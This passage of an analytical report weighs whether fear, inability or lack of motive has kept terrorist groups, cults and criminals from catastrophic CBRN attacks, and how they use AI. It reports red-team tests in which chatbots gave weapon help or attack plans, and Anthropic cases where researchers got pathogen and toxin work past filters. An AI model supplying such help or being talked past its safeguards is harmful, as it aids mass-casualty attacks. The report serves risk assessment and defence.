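Trager and Zagorcheva infer that the MILF changed its behaviour because the two governments had put its political goals at risk. The group had worked with al-Qaida before, so it wasn't simply uninterested in such work. The argument is reasonable, but the ambassador's clearest public warnings came in 2003, after the MILF had made its promise. Trager and Zagorcheva think officials probably made other threats in private, which would explain the timing if confirmed.

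The MILF may have had other reasons to cooperate. It had agreed to a ceasefire in November 2001 and may have mainly wanted a good settlement. It had also publicly condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, so it may have lost interest in al-Qaida without any threat. It is also unclear how completely the MILF cut its ties. According to the headline of an October 2003 news report that Trager and Zagorcheva cite, Jemaah Islamiah was still working with the group.

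For comparison, they describe the two governments' use of force against Abu Sayyaf. In an operation in the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings. This is better evidence that force has limits than that deterrence works, because Abu Sayyaf was smaller than the MILF and more interested in money, and nobody offered it a similar bargain.

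Of the four explanations for an attack that does not happen, fear of consequences best fits the MILF's break with al-Qaida (moderate confidence). The MILF seems to have feared losing the chance of a political settlement, and it eventually signed a peace agreement in 2014. But the two governments were trying to stop it from sheltering and training terrorists, not from causing a catastrophe. Trager and Zagorcheva present no evidence that the MILF ever sought a weapon that could kill thousands, so the simplest explanation for why it never carried out a catastrophic attack is that it did not want to.

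The bargain also didn't bind every former member of the group. A faction known as the Pentagon Gang left in 2001 and continued kidnapping and extortion. An army can manage a few dozen kidnappers, but not a faction of that size with the means to start an epidemic.

### Hezbollah and Israel

In the early 1990s, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah was fighting Israeli troops and an allied militia in southern Lebanon. When one side carried out a successful attack, the other often retaliated against civilians. In 1996, Israel began a large bombardment that one of its generals said was meant to "break Hezbollah". About 400,000 Lebanese fled north and many civilians died, including 102 who were sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah kept firing rockets into northern Israel throughout.

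The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, then negotiated an agreement that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and that Israel and its allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Both sides could still fight each other's forces in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva, writing almost ten years later, judged that the agreement had generally worked.

In their view, Israel could not make Hezbollah give up its goals, but could make it limit its methods. Smaller attacks on soldiers still helped Hezbollah's cause, while attacks inside Israel risked a response that might leave the group unable to fight. The arrangement resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma in that each side expected to face the other again, could usually tell who had broken the rules, and could retaliate within days, none of which would be true in an anonymous epidemic.

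But the threat may not have been the main reason for restraint. The agreement also protected the people whose support Hezbollah needed. The refugees put pressure on the Lebanese government, which put pressure on Hezbollah, and Syria may have pressured Hezbollah too. Israel then withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, which removed much of the reason for fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva say only that the conflict "may" be an example of this kind of deterrence.

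The restraint did not last. In July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah fighters crossed the border and captured two Israeli soldiers. A war of about a month followed, in which Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known it would lead to such a war. If he was being honest, he feared a major war but badly underestimated the chance of causing one, and the same error would be more dangerous in a group with weapons more destructive than rockets.

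Fear of consequences is again the best explanation for the limits Hezbollah observed after 1996, and we can be fairly confident that it played some part. The case is much weaker evidence that such fear stops groups from using catastrophic weapons. Hezbollah may have been deterred because it had territory, a large constituency and foreign sponsors to lose, or it may not have wanted to use such a weapon at all, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases.

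### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had no comparable bargain to protect. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and obscure apocalyptic beliefs. It recruited talented scientists and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, and few non-state groups have been better placed to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

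Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its attempts to spread disease are not known to have made anyone ill. It had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. By Bergen's count, the subway attack killed only 13 people, even though the trains were crowded and enclosed. Bergen concludes that even terrorists with scientific knowledge and plenty of money could only build "weapons of mass disruption", which spread panic but kill relatively few people.

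The best explanation for why Aum did not cause a catastrophe is that it lacked the ability. Fear and moral norms cannot explain it, because Aum's members released a nerve agent among commuters and had attacked before. We can be more confident of this explanation than of any conclusion about the MILF or Hezbollah. There is some doubt about how much Aum was trying to achieve with the subway attack, because Japanese courts found that its leader ordered it to disrupt a police raid he expected. A group in less of a hurry might have killed more people.

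The expected raid also shows how deterrence by punishment can fail. The prospect of arrest gives most criminals a reason to stop, but Aum's leaders apparently thought the police would come whatever they did. That left little value in refraining, in terms of the deterrence formula. Early arrests could still have prevented the attack, but the threat of arrest led the group to attack sooner.

Aum's failure is harder to interpret as evidence about AI, because its implications depend on why the cult failed. If its scientists lacked specific knowledge, a modern AI system might supply some of it. If they had the knowledge but lacked practical experience, AI might help less. If the main problems were haste, secrecy and a leader nobody dared to contradict, good technical advice could have been ignored. A chatbot might help with the last problem, since it can criticise a plan when members are afraid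 to, but only if someone in the group is willing to act on the criticism.

Aum is therefore poor evidence that a well-funded group with access to today's AI would fail. It is better evidence about motive, because it shows that an organisation with money, members and a comfortable existence could risk all of this for a mass-casualty attack.

### Al-Qaida and the Islamic State

Al-Qaida's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction years before the September 11 attacks. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that when American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, they found laboratories, videotapes of experiments and plans for chemical weapons in al-Qaida's compounds. Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a "Muslim religious duty". His deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the biological and nuclear work.

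Al-Qaida's nuclear work did not get far. Bergen recounts that before September 11, bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his job because of his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have material for a bomb, and Mahmood sketched how one might work. The claim was almost certainly false, as the group had probably bought radioactive waste. But the meeting showed that al-Qaida's leaders were interested and could find sympathetic scientists.

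Harmouch finds that al-Qaida's writings treated such weapons both as weapons to use and as a way to offset the West's military superiority. The Saudi cleric's 2003 ruling in favour of using them on American civilians fits the first purpose, and bin Laden's 2001 claim to have them as a deterrent fits the second. The ruling suggests that at least some potential supporters had moral doubts, since someone thought it was worth writing. It also shows how easily a determined group can find an authority to answer those doubts.

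There is one reported case of al-Qaida calling off an attack. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later wrote that Zawahiri had cancelled a planned gas attack on the New York subway because he had something better in mind. The public cannot check the intelligence behind this account. If the account is accurate, Zawahiri held back in the hope of a larger attack later. This is what Trager and Zagorcheva call temporary deterrence, except that no threat seems to have been needed.

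Lack of ability best explains al-Qaida's failure to carry out a catastrophic attack with these weapons. This explanation merits high confidence for the period up to 2001, when the group had a safe base, active programmes and leaders who said that they wanted the weapons. It merits somewhat less for later years, because the group was under constant attack, its leaders may have changed their minds, and their public statements are a poor guide to their plans. In June 2025, a senior figure in its Yemeni branch repeated that preparations for an attack bigger than September 11 were continuing, though slowly, but propagandists have good reason to say this even if it is false.

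#### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq used chemical weapons, setting off a series of crude chlorine bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the people responsible, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. American forces tracked down the supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers.

This branch later became the Islamic State, which at its height had about 30,000 fighters and governed more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi soldiers and Kurdish forces in Syria. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, but of much lower quality than that used in the First World War. Bergen takes this as further evidence of how difficult the work was, since even a group that could tax millions of people failed to create an effective programme.

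The Islamic State fits poorly with the argument that groups with territory will hold back. It had cities, revenue and a population to lose, but still used chemical weapons. One possible reason is that its enemies were already trying to destroy it, so it had little to gain by refraining. Another is that it may not have expected its chemical attacks, which were small and mostly against soldiers, to make its situation much worse. Neither reason would justify confidence that it would have refrained from a catastrophic attack. As with Aum, the most likely reason it didn't carry one out is that it couldn't, though nobody can know what its leaders would have done with a weapon that might have spread through their own cities.

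Individuals who sympathised with these groups have had even less success. Bergen describes three who tried to make the poison ricin or had the material for it, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None of them used it, but they cannot be counted as examples of restraint because the authorities intervened in each case.

### What the Maryland database records

Writers return to Aum and al-Qaida because they were unusual, so these well-known cases can give a distorted picture. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* gives public access to a much longer list of events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that the database contains 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The rest were mostly plots that the police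 stopped or the plotters abandoned.

Very few of the 284 attacks could have killed thousands of people, and the total is not a count of successful acquisitions of weapons of mass destruction. About 84% involved a chemical, and only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. Only 65 of the 284 are known to have killed anyone through the chemical, biological or radiological material itself. The 284 attacks together killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack.

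Binder also breaks the events down by ideology. The last column below gives the share that became an attack or attempted attack, whether or not it worked.

| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |

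The figures can't show that a low share is a sign of restraint. Some anti-abortion extremists probably considered such an attack without going through with it, and their plots left no public record. The low share for right-wing extremists could mean that they lost interest, that they were incompetent, or that the police were good at catching them.

#### How the records are biased

The researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators or attackers, so countries with open courts and a free press appear more often. In a companion database of 541 individuals, 35% were active in the United States. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts publish more, rather than because Americans are much more likely to try.

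A single group or announcement can also change the totals. The Chinese government reported 22 events by one group in 1998, all but two of the events it reported in the whole period. Aum was responsible for the surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaida in Iraq for another in 2007, and the Islamic State for a third between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. Because the database partly reflects a few wars and one cult, its average is a poor guide to what a typical extremist would do.

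Most purely criminal attacks are missing. Binder's team has begun a separate list of these, with 71 events so far, mainly from 2014 to 2023. They caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, sometimes because the attacker neither knew nor cared what would happen to bystanders. One criminal group released a fumigation chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. It also controlled a fumigation company that gave it access to a considerably more dangerous chemical. Binder cites this as a reason to worry about what an ideological attacker might do with similar access. The case may equally be a small example of restraint, since a group that wants to harm a nightclub's business has no obvious use for a massacre. Nobody has published evidence of why the group used the less dangerous chemical.

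The data also end in 2024, so they cannot show whether the much more capable AI models of 2025 and 2026 have led to more attempts. The number of events had been falling since about 2000, apart from a few surges, and no year after 2017 had more than ten.

#### Plots that the plotters abandoned

The records most relevant to restraint are 32 plots that the plotters are known to have given up. In at least 12, they went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. An Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot in 2017, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the police intervened. A British couple who had planned to use ricin in 2016 switched to a bomb.

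These plotters still wanted to kill, but had lost confidence in a method or found a better one. At most, they were deterred by denial and then switched methods. The reasons for the other 20 abandonments are less clear, and some may have involved fear or conscience. Binder considers it possible, though not demonstrated, that a significant number of people who carried out conventional attacks had first explored a CBRN attack and given up. If so, the true number of abandoned plots could be much higher, and many may have been abandoned because they were too difficult.

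### Will the old barriers last?

Bergen argues that the fears of the Bush years were hype but that similar fears about AI are justified. After September 11, American leaders invaded Iraq partly because they feared that Saddam Hussein would supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but he had none. The war killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and brought together former officials of his regime and the al-Qaida members who went on to build chlorine bombs. Bergen believes that terrorists failed in this period because the barriers to entry were high, and that AI and synthetic biology are now likely to lower them.

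He points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 people behind five major attacks on Western targets, Bergen and the researcher Swati Pandey found that all the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and most of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, usually engineering. Such people could probably make good use of AI. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram say it has used AI for years (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

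Aum had trained scientists and the Islamic State could recruit from all over the world, so neither lacked educated people, yet both fell far short of a catastrophic weapon. An engineering degree is also of limited help in growing a virus. Binder finds that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The Maryland data are incomplete, recording the education of only 148 of the 541 individuals, but 105 of those 148 had at least some university education. Binder's finding and the Maryland figures could both be true if most of those 105 had studied unrelated subjects or had never worked in a laboratory.

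Bergen also gives weight to the fact that the heads of AI companies, not politicians, are sounding the alarm this time. They know their systems well, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists and may benefit if people think their products are powerful. Tests of the models are better evidence. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction, and found that 15 provided information beyond what was publicly available and that a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. This shows that safeguards are weak, but not how many of the people who received such help could act on it.

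Other analysts expect less change. In an earlier issue of CTC Sentinel (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that AI can make some terrorist activities faster and easier, but that evidence that it fundamentally alters terrorism is limited. CSIS likewise expects AI to strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by people acting alone, and also to help the authorities. Both judgements are about terrorism in general, so they could be right about nearly every attack and still be wrong about a rare catastrophic one.

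Bergen accepts that terrorists tend to use simple methods that work. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as died from the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a leading US biological weapons researcher. The comparison helps explain why someone who wants to kill dozens of people would choose a gun. It is less useful for judging what an expert could do, because a person who mails letters to chosen journalists and politicians may not be trying to kill as many people as possible.

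The absence of a catastrophe in the Maryland data is also weaker evidence of lasting barriers than it first appears. None of the 284 attacks killed a thousand people. But if each had had an independent 1 in 200 chance of doing so, the chance of seeing no such disaster would still have been about 24%. At roughly eight attempts a year, the same odds would produce a catastrophe about once every 25 years. The real odds were probably much lower, since most of these attacks were far too crude to kill on that scale. The record alone can't establish how much lower, and it is even weaker evidence about attempts with better tools.

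The strongest argument for lasting barriers concerns tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner who has read how to grow cells may still not recognize that a particular dish looks slightly wrong. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI, which is consistent with this argument. But some of the difficulty came from poor advice that newer models no longer give, so it isn't clear how much of the barrier is tacit.

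Righetti separates three obstacles for a lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic: identifying a suitable virus, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation without being caught. AI could help with one and leave the others in place. Righetti estimates that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could currently make a virus in a laboratory, and that this would rise to about 11% if AI became an effective laboratory coach. These figures are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. A lack of tacit skill would still stop almost nine in ten of these graduates, but eleven times as many as now could succeed.

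## What armed groups and criminals have been seen doing with AI

Armed groups and criminals already use AI. Some of this use is known from police investigations, AI companies' records and interviews with former fighters. Most of it involves propaganda, planning, conventional weapons and theft. No attacker in the best-documented cases came close to causing a catastrophe.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed account is of Boko Haram, an insurgent movement in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that in 57 interviews, 27 people described both factions using commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

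Fighters used AI to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and review failed attacks. One recalled that the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an operation, and later learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Another told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that "AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). In terms of the deterrence formula, they believed AI raised their chance of success and reduced their losses in preparing.

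Both factions set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up to commanders or the unit. So the people who decided what to ask were often leaders with an organisation to lose, and a threat that deterred them could restrain much of the group's use of AI. That control is fragile, though, because a fighter who leaves the group can open his own account.

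Some former members of the group said in interviews that they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI remained conventional. Such statements are easy to make and don't mean that the leaders had a plan, but they are a reason to doubt that insurgents with territory and supporters will always rule these weapons out.

Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Islamic State-linked trainers were visiting the camps in the same period and may account for some of the improvement that former members credited to AI. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so their accounts mostly concern models far weaker than today's.

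### Islamic State supporters

Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe less centralised use of AI among supporters of the Islamic State. Supporters began experimenting with generative AI around 2023, mainly to make propaganda images and, later, news bulletins and translations. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was basic and included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business.

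In the group's online chat rooms, supporters have also discussed using AI for explosives, cyberattacks and drones. Broekaert and Clarke found more such talk than evidence that anyone had done the technical work. They point out that Islamic State supporters often try a new technology before the organisation endorses it. The leaders may not know what their supporters are trying, so a threat against them is less useful than it might be against Boko Haram's leaders.

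### Weapons and biology in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

Anthropic attributes the Yemeni case to a "cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen". The cell was working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and other missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

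The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from context that the cell belonged to the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not name the group. If the newspaper is right, the case fits how territorial insurgents with coercive goals are expected to behave, since a group can threaten to use missiles, hold them back and bargain over them.

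One of the Russian cases is harder to classify as state or non-state. Anthropic thinks a small team of freelancers, not a state body, was building software for a swarm of armed drones that could select and attack people without human approval. The team claimed to have Russian government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work.

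The five biological cases have attracted the most attention.

| Work the user wanted help with | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for research on making chikungunya virus more dangerous | Blocked it, though Claude later helped edit related documents |
| Planning and analysing research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application for research on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Allowed it |
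| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins, with medicines as the stated aim | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Most had links to state institutions or research programmes, and none of the cases involves a known terrorist group or cult. Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that a biological attack is imminent.

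The smallpox-related project proposed deleting a gene to weaken a virus, although Kaelber describes all five users as seeking help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's filters let through most of the work in three of the five cases, even though the New York Times' headline refers to blocked efforts. The company later banned accounts for breaking its rules, including one against use from certain countries.

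The filters are designed to let this work through. They are meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and they cannot reliably tell whether an expert studying a toxin wants to make a painkiller or a poison. This form of denial therefore works best against the people Amodei worries about most, who have the motive but not the training. Experts can get more help than novices, but they usually also have more to lose.

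### Attackers acting alone

Police and investigators have described a few cases in which individuals consulted chatbots. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that law enforcement called this the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

In April 2025, Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found ChatGPT conversations containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot.

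CSIS cites a third case, a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleges in a charge sheet that the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. He also had links to al-Qaida's South Asian branch, so he may not have been acting alone.

All three reportedly asked about conventional explosives. It is hard to say whether AI made much difference, because people built bombs from manuals and websites long before chatbots existed.

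According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Part of this increase may reflect how common chatbots have become. If 10% of plotters used one in one year and 40% did in the next, AI-assisted plots would quadruple even if the total number of plots stayed the same. Police may also have become more likely to check suspects' chatbot conversations.

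Chatbots' refusals probably don't explain why so few cases are known. Juelich recounts that in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators asked. If help with conventional attacks is this easy to get, a more likely explanation is that very few people want it, or that most who do never come to public attention.

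### What companies and researchers cannot see

A company can monitor only its own systems, and nobody monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. The chikungunya application came through a platform whose developer later routed sensitive requests to a competitor's models. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical ones, so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is. It also says that openly stated malicious intent often suggests an unsophisticated user. A skilled attacker may look like any other scientist, so a company that searches for obvious threats will mostly find careless people.

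These gaps can easily hide a small number of serious attempts. Suppose that 20 groups asked a chatbot for help with a catastrophic weapon, and that each had a 50% chance of using a particular company's models. If the company noticed 40% of such users and published a quarter of the cases it noticed, each group would have a 5% chance of appearing in its reports. If these chances were independent, there would be about a 36% chance that the company published nothing about any of the 20.

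Restraint is even harder to observe, because someone who decides against an attack before asking a chatbot about it leaves no record. Broekaert and Clarke argue that few AI-assisted plots are known because visibility is limited, not because there are no others. They are right that many plots never become public, but limited visibility alone does not show how many more there are.

### Conventional aims or limited means?

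Armed groups may ask AI for help with propaganda, planning and conventional weapons because those serve their aims. CSIS argues that even the Islamic State has constituents it would not want to harm in large numbers, and that a large biological attack would be hard to carry out, unpredictable and possibly counterproductive. Breaking Defense adds that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. It gives the hypothetical example of militants using AI to translate the manual for a captured Russian machine gun, which is close to what former Boko Haram members describe.

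The other explanation is that some of these groups would do more harm if they could. Boko Haram's former members were mostly describing models from 2024 or earlier, when trials found no significant uplift for planning biological attacks. According to Broekaert and Clarke, violent groups typically experiment clumsily with a technology, then refine their use of it, and only then make a breakthrough. We would therefore expect modest use in the first few years even from a group with much more destructive ambitions.

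Failed requests would help distinguish the two explanations, because a group that wants a catastrophic weapon but lacks the means might ask about one repeatedly and get refusals or bad advice, while a group with no interest has no reason to ask. AI companies have some of this information but have published little of it. It would also be informative if groups with access to the much stronger models of 2026 still asked only about conventional weapons.

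The first explanation is currently better for groups with supporters and territory, because it accounts for both what they do with AI and what they don't. But the openness of some former Boko Haram members is a reason not to rely on it completely.

The argument is much weaker for people who have no supporters to alienate. CSIS makes an exception for cults and for those the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and want to bring about its collapse. Many of them seek mass casualties, according to CSIS. For them, a lack of means is the more natural explanation, and Boko Haram's behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do.

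### Criminals who want money

Criminals are probably the non-state actors who have gained most from AI so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in these attacks since September. The NCSC partly blames cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to AI. It says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses and have gained no new capability, but that AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

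Earlier in November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. This is consistent with the later report, since the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses.

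Martin reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, also warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence in computer security. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it added. Anthropic describes individual criminals and an activist hacker who each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

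RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a lecture in which Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that states, rather than criminals, were behind about three quarters of them.

#### Why extortion needs solvent victims

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, criminals would commit more theft and extortion without gaining a new interest in killing people.

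Anthropic's cases fit this prediction. They include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. One ran a shop for stolen payment card details. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies he was also extorting.

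Extortion schemes depend on companies that can pay, banks that can process payments, and victims who believe that paying will help. Suppose a gang demands $1 million from each of 100 hospitals and expects 30 to pay. If it instead destroyed the region's power and banking systems, the hospitals might have no way to send the $30 million, and the government would put far more effort into finding the gang. A gang that plans to extort people again next year also needs a reputation for keeping its promises.

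In May 2021, an attack by the ransomware group DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline serving the eastern United States. DarkSide then said its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets in future. The statement may have been meant to avoid retaliation, but it suggests that the group had caused more disruption than it wanted.

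#### Accidents and sales

DarkSide's case also shows that criminals can misjudge the damage they will do. AI may increase this danger by letting them attack more systems with less attention to each. In one of Anthropic's cases, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, hackers who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If this was true and there were enough chargers, someone experimenting with them could have accidentally disrupted the local electricity supply.

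Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals who don't want anyone to die break into 20,000 organisations a year, and that each break-in has an independent one-in-a-million chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. The annual chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%. If AI led to ten times as many break-ins, it would be about 18%.

The threat of punishment for a catastrophe has little effect on people who do not expect to cause one. Governments can make criminals more careful by punishing reckless attacks on the computer systems of hospitals or power companies even when nobody dies. Securing those systems is more dependable because it works whatever the intruder intended.

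Unlike an extortionist, someone who sells hacking tools or access to AI gets paid before the buyer attacks anyone, so the seller's income doesn't depend on the victims' survival. The seller may not know what the buyer wants. One reseller in Anthropic's biological cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

Suppose a seller has 5,000 customers who pay $100 each. Turning away one who seems dangerous would cost only $100, but spending $20 to check each customer would take a fifth of the seller's revenue, so a seller who cares only about profit would rather not check.

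The threat of punishment may still deter sellers, who usually expect to survive the attack and have income and freedom to lose. Governments could hold them responsible for attacks that their reckless sales make possible, much as they threaten terrorists' financiers. But the authorities would have to find them, and closing their accounts is not enough. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in the chikungunya case, but the platform's operator was back within days.

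## Expert estimates of how often someone would try

Nobody can observe how many people would try to start an epidemic if AI made it feasible, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. Righetti's model, the most detailed attempt, covers "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, as well as anthrax, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so a low result wouldn't mean that AI-enabled catastrophes in general were unlikely.

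### Six numbers multiplied together

The calculation for each group of people is

Chance of an epidemic in a year = A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if the police left them alone. O is the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory and avoid detection. R is the intent rate, which Righetti calls the "radicalization rate" and defines as the share who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Multiplying the result by D, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year.

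| Before AI assistance | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would succeed outside ideal conditions (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Intent rate per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
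| Expected attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

Together, the three groups account for about 0.0077 attacks per year, or one every 130 years. If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk is 0.0077 × 0.2, or about 0.15%. This calculation uses O as the share who succeed, as in the main text of Righetti's report, although a summary table in the report labels it as the share who would be caught or stopped.

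Some of these numbers have much better support than others. A comes mostly from statistics on degrees and wealth. One of several methods for estimating O was to assume four difficult practical steps, each with a 30% chance of failure, which gives 0.7⁴, or 24%. Experts disagree strongly about L, and some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty. To account for the uncertainty, he ran simulations that drew each number from a range. The 90% credible interval for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The central estimate of expected deaths is 2,000 per year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000.

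### What AI would change

Righetti's main AI scenario has two thresholds. First, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. Second, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models came nowhere near the first threshold, though current models are much stronger.

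| With AI, before new safeguards | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make the virus (L) | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Intent rate per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |
| Share of total risk (before AI) | 21% (76%) | 61% (20%) | 18% (3%) |

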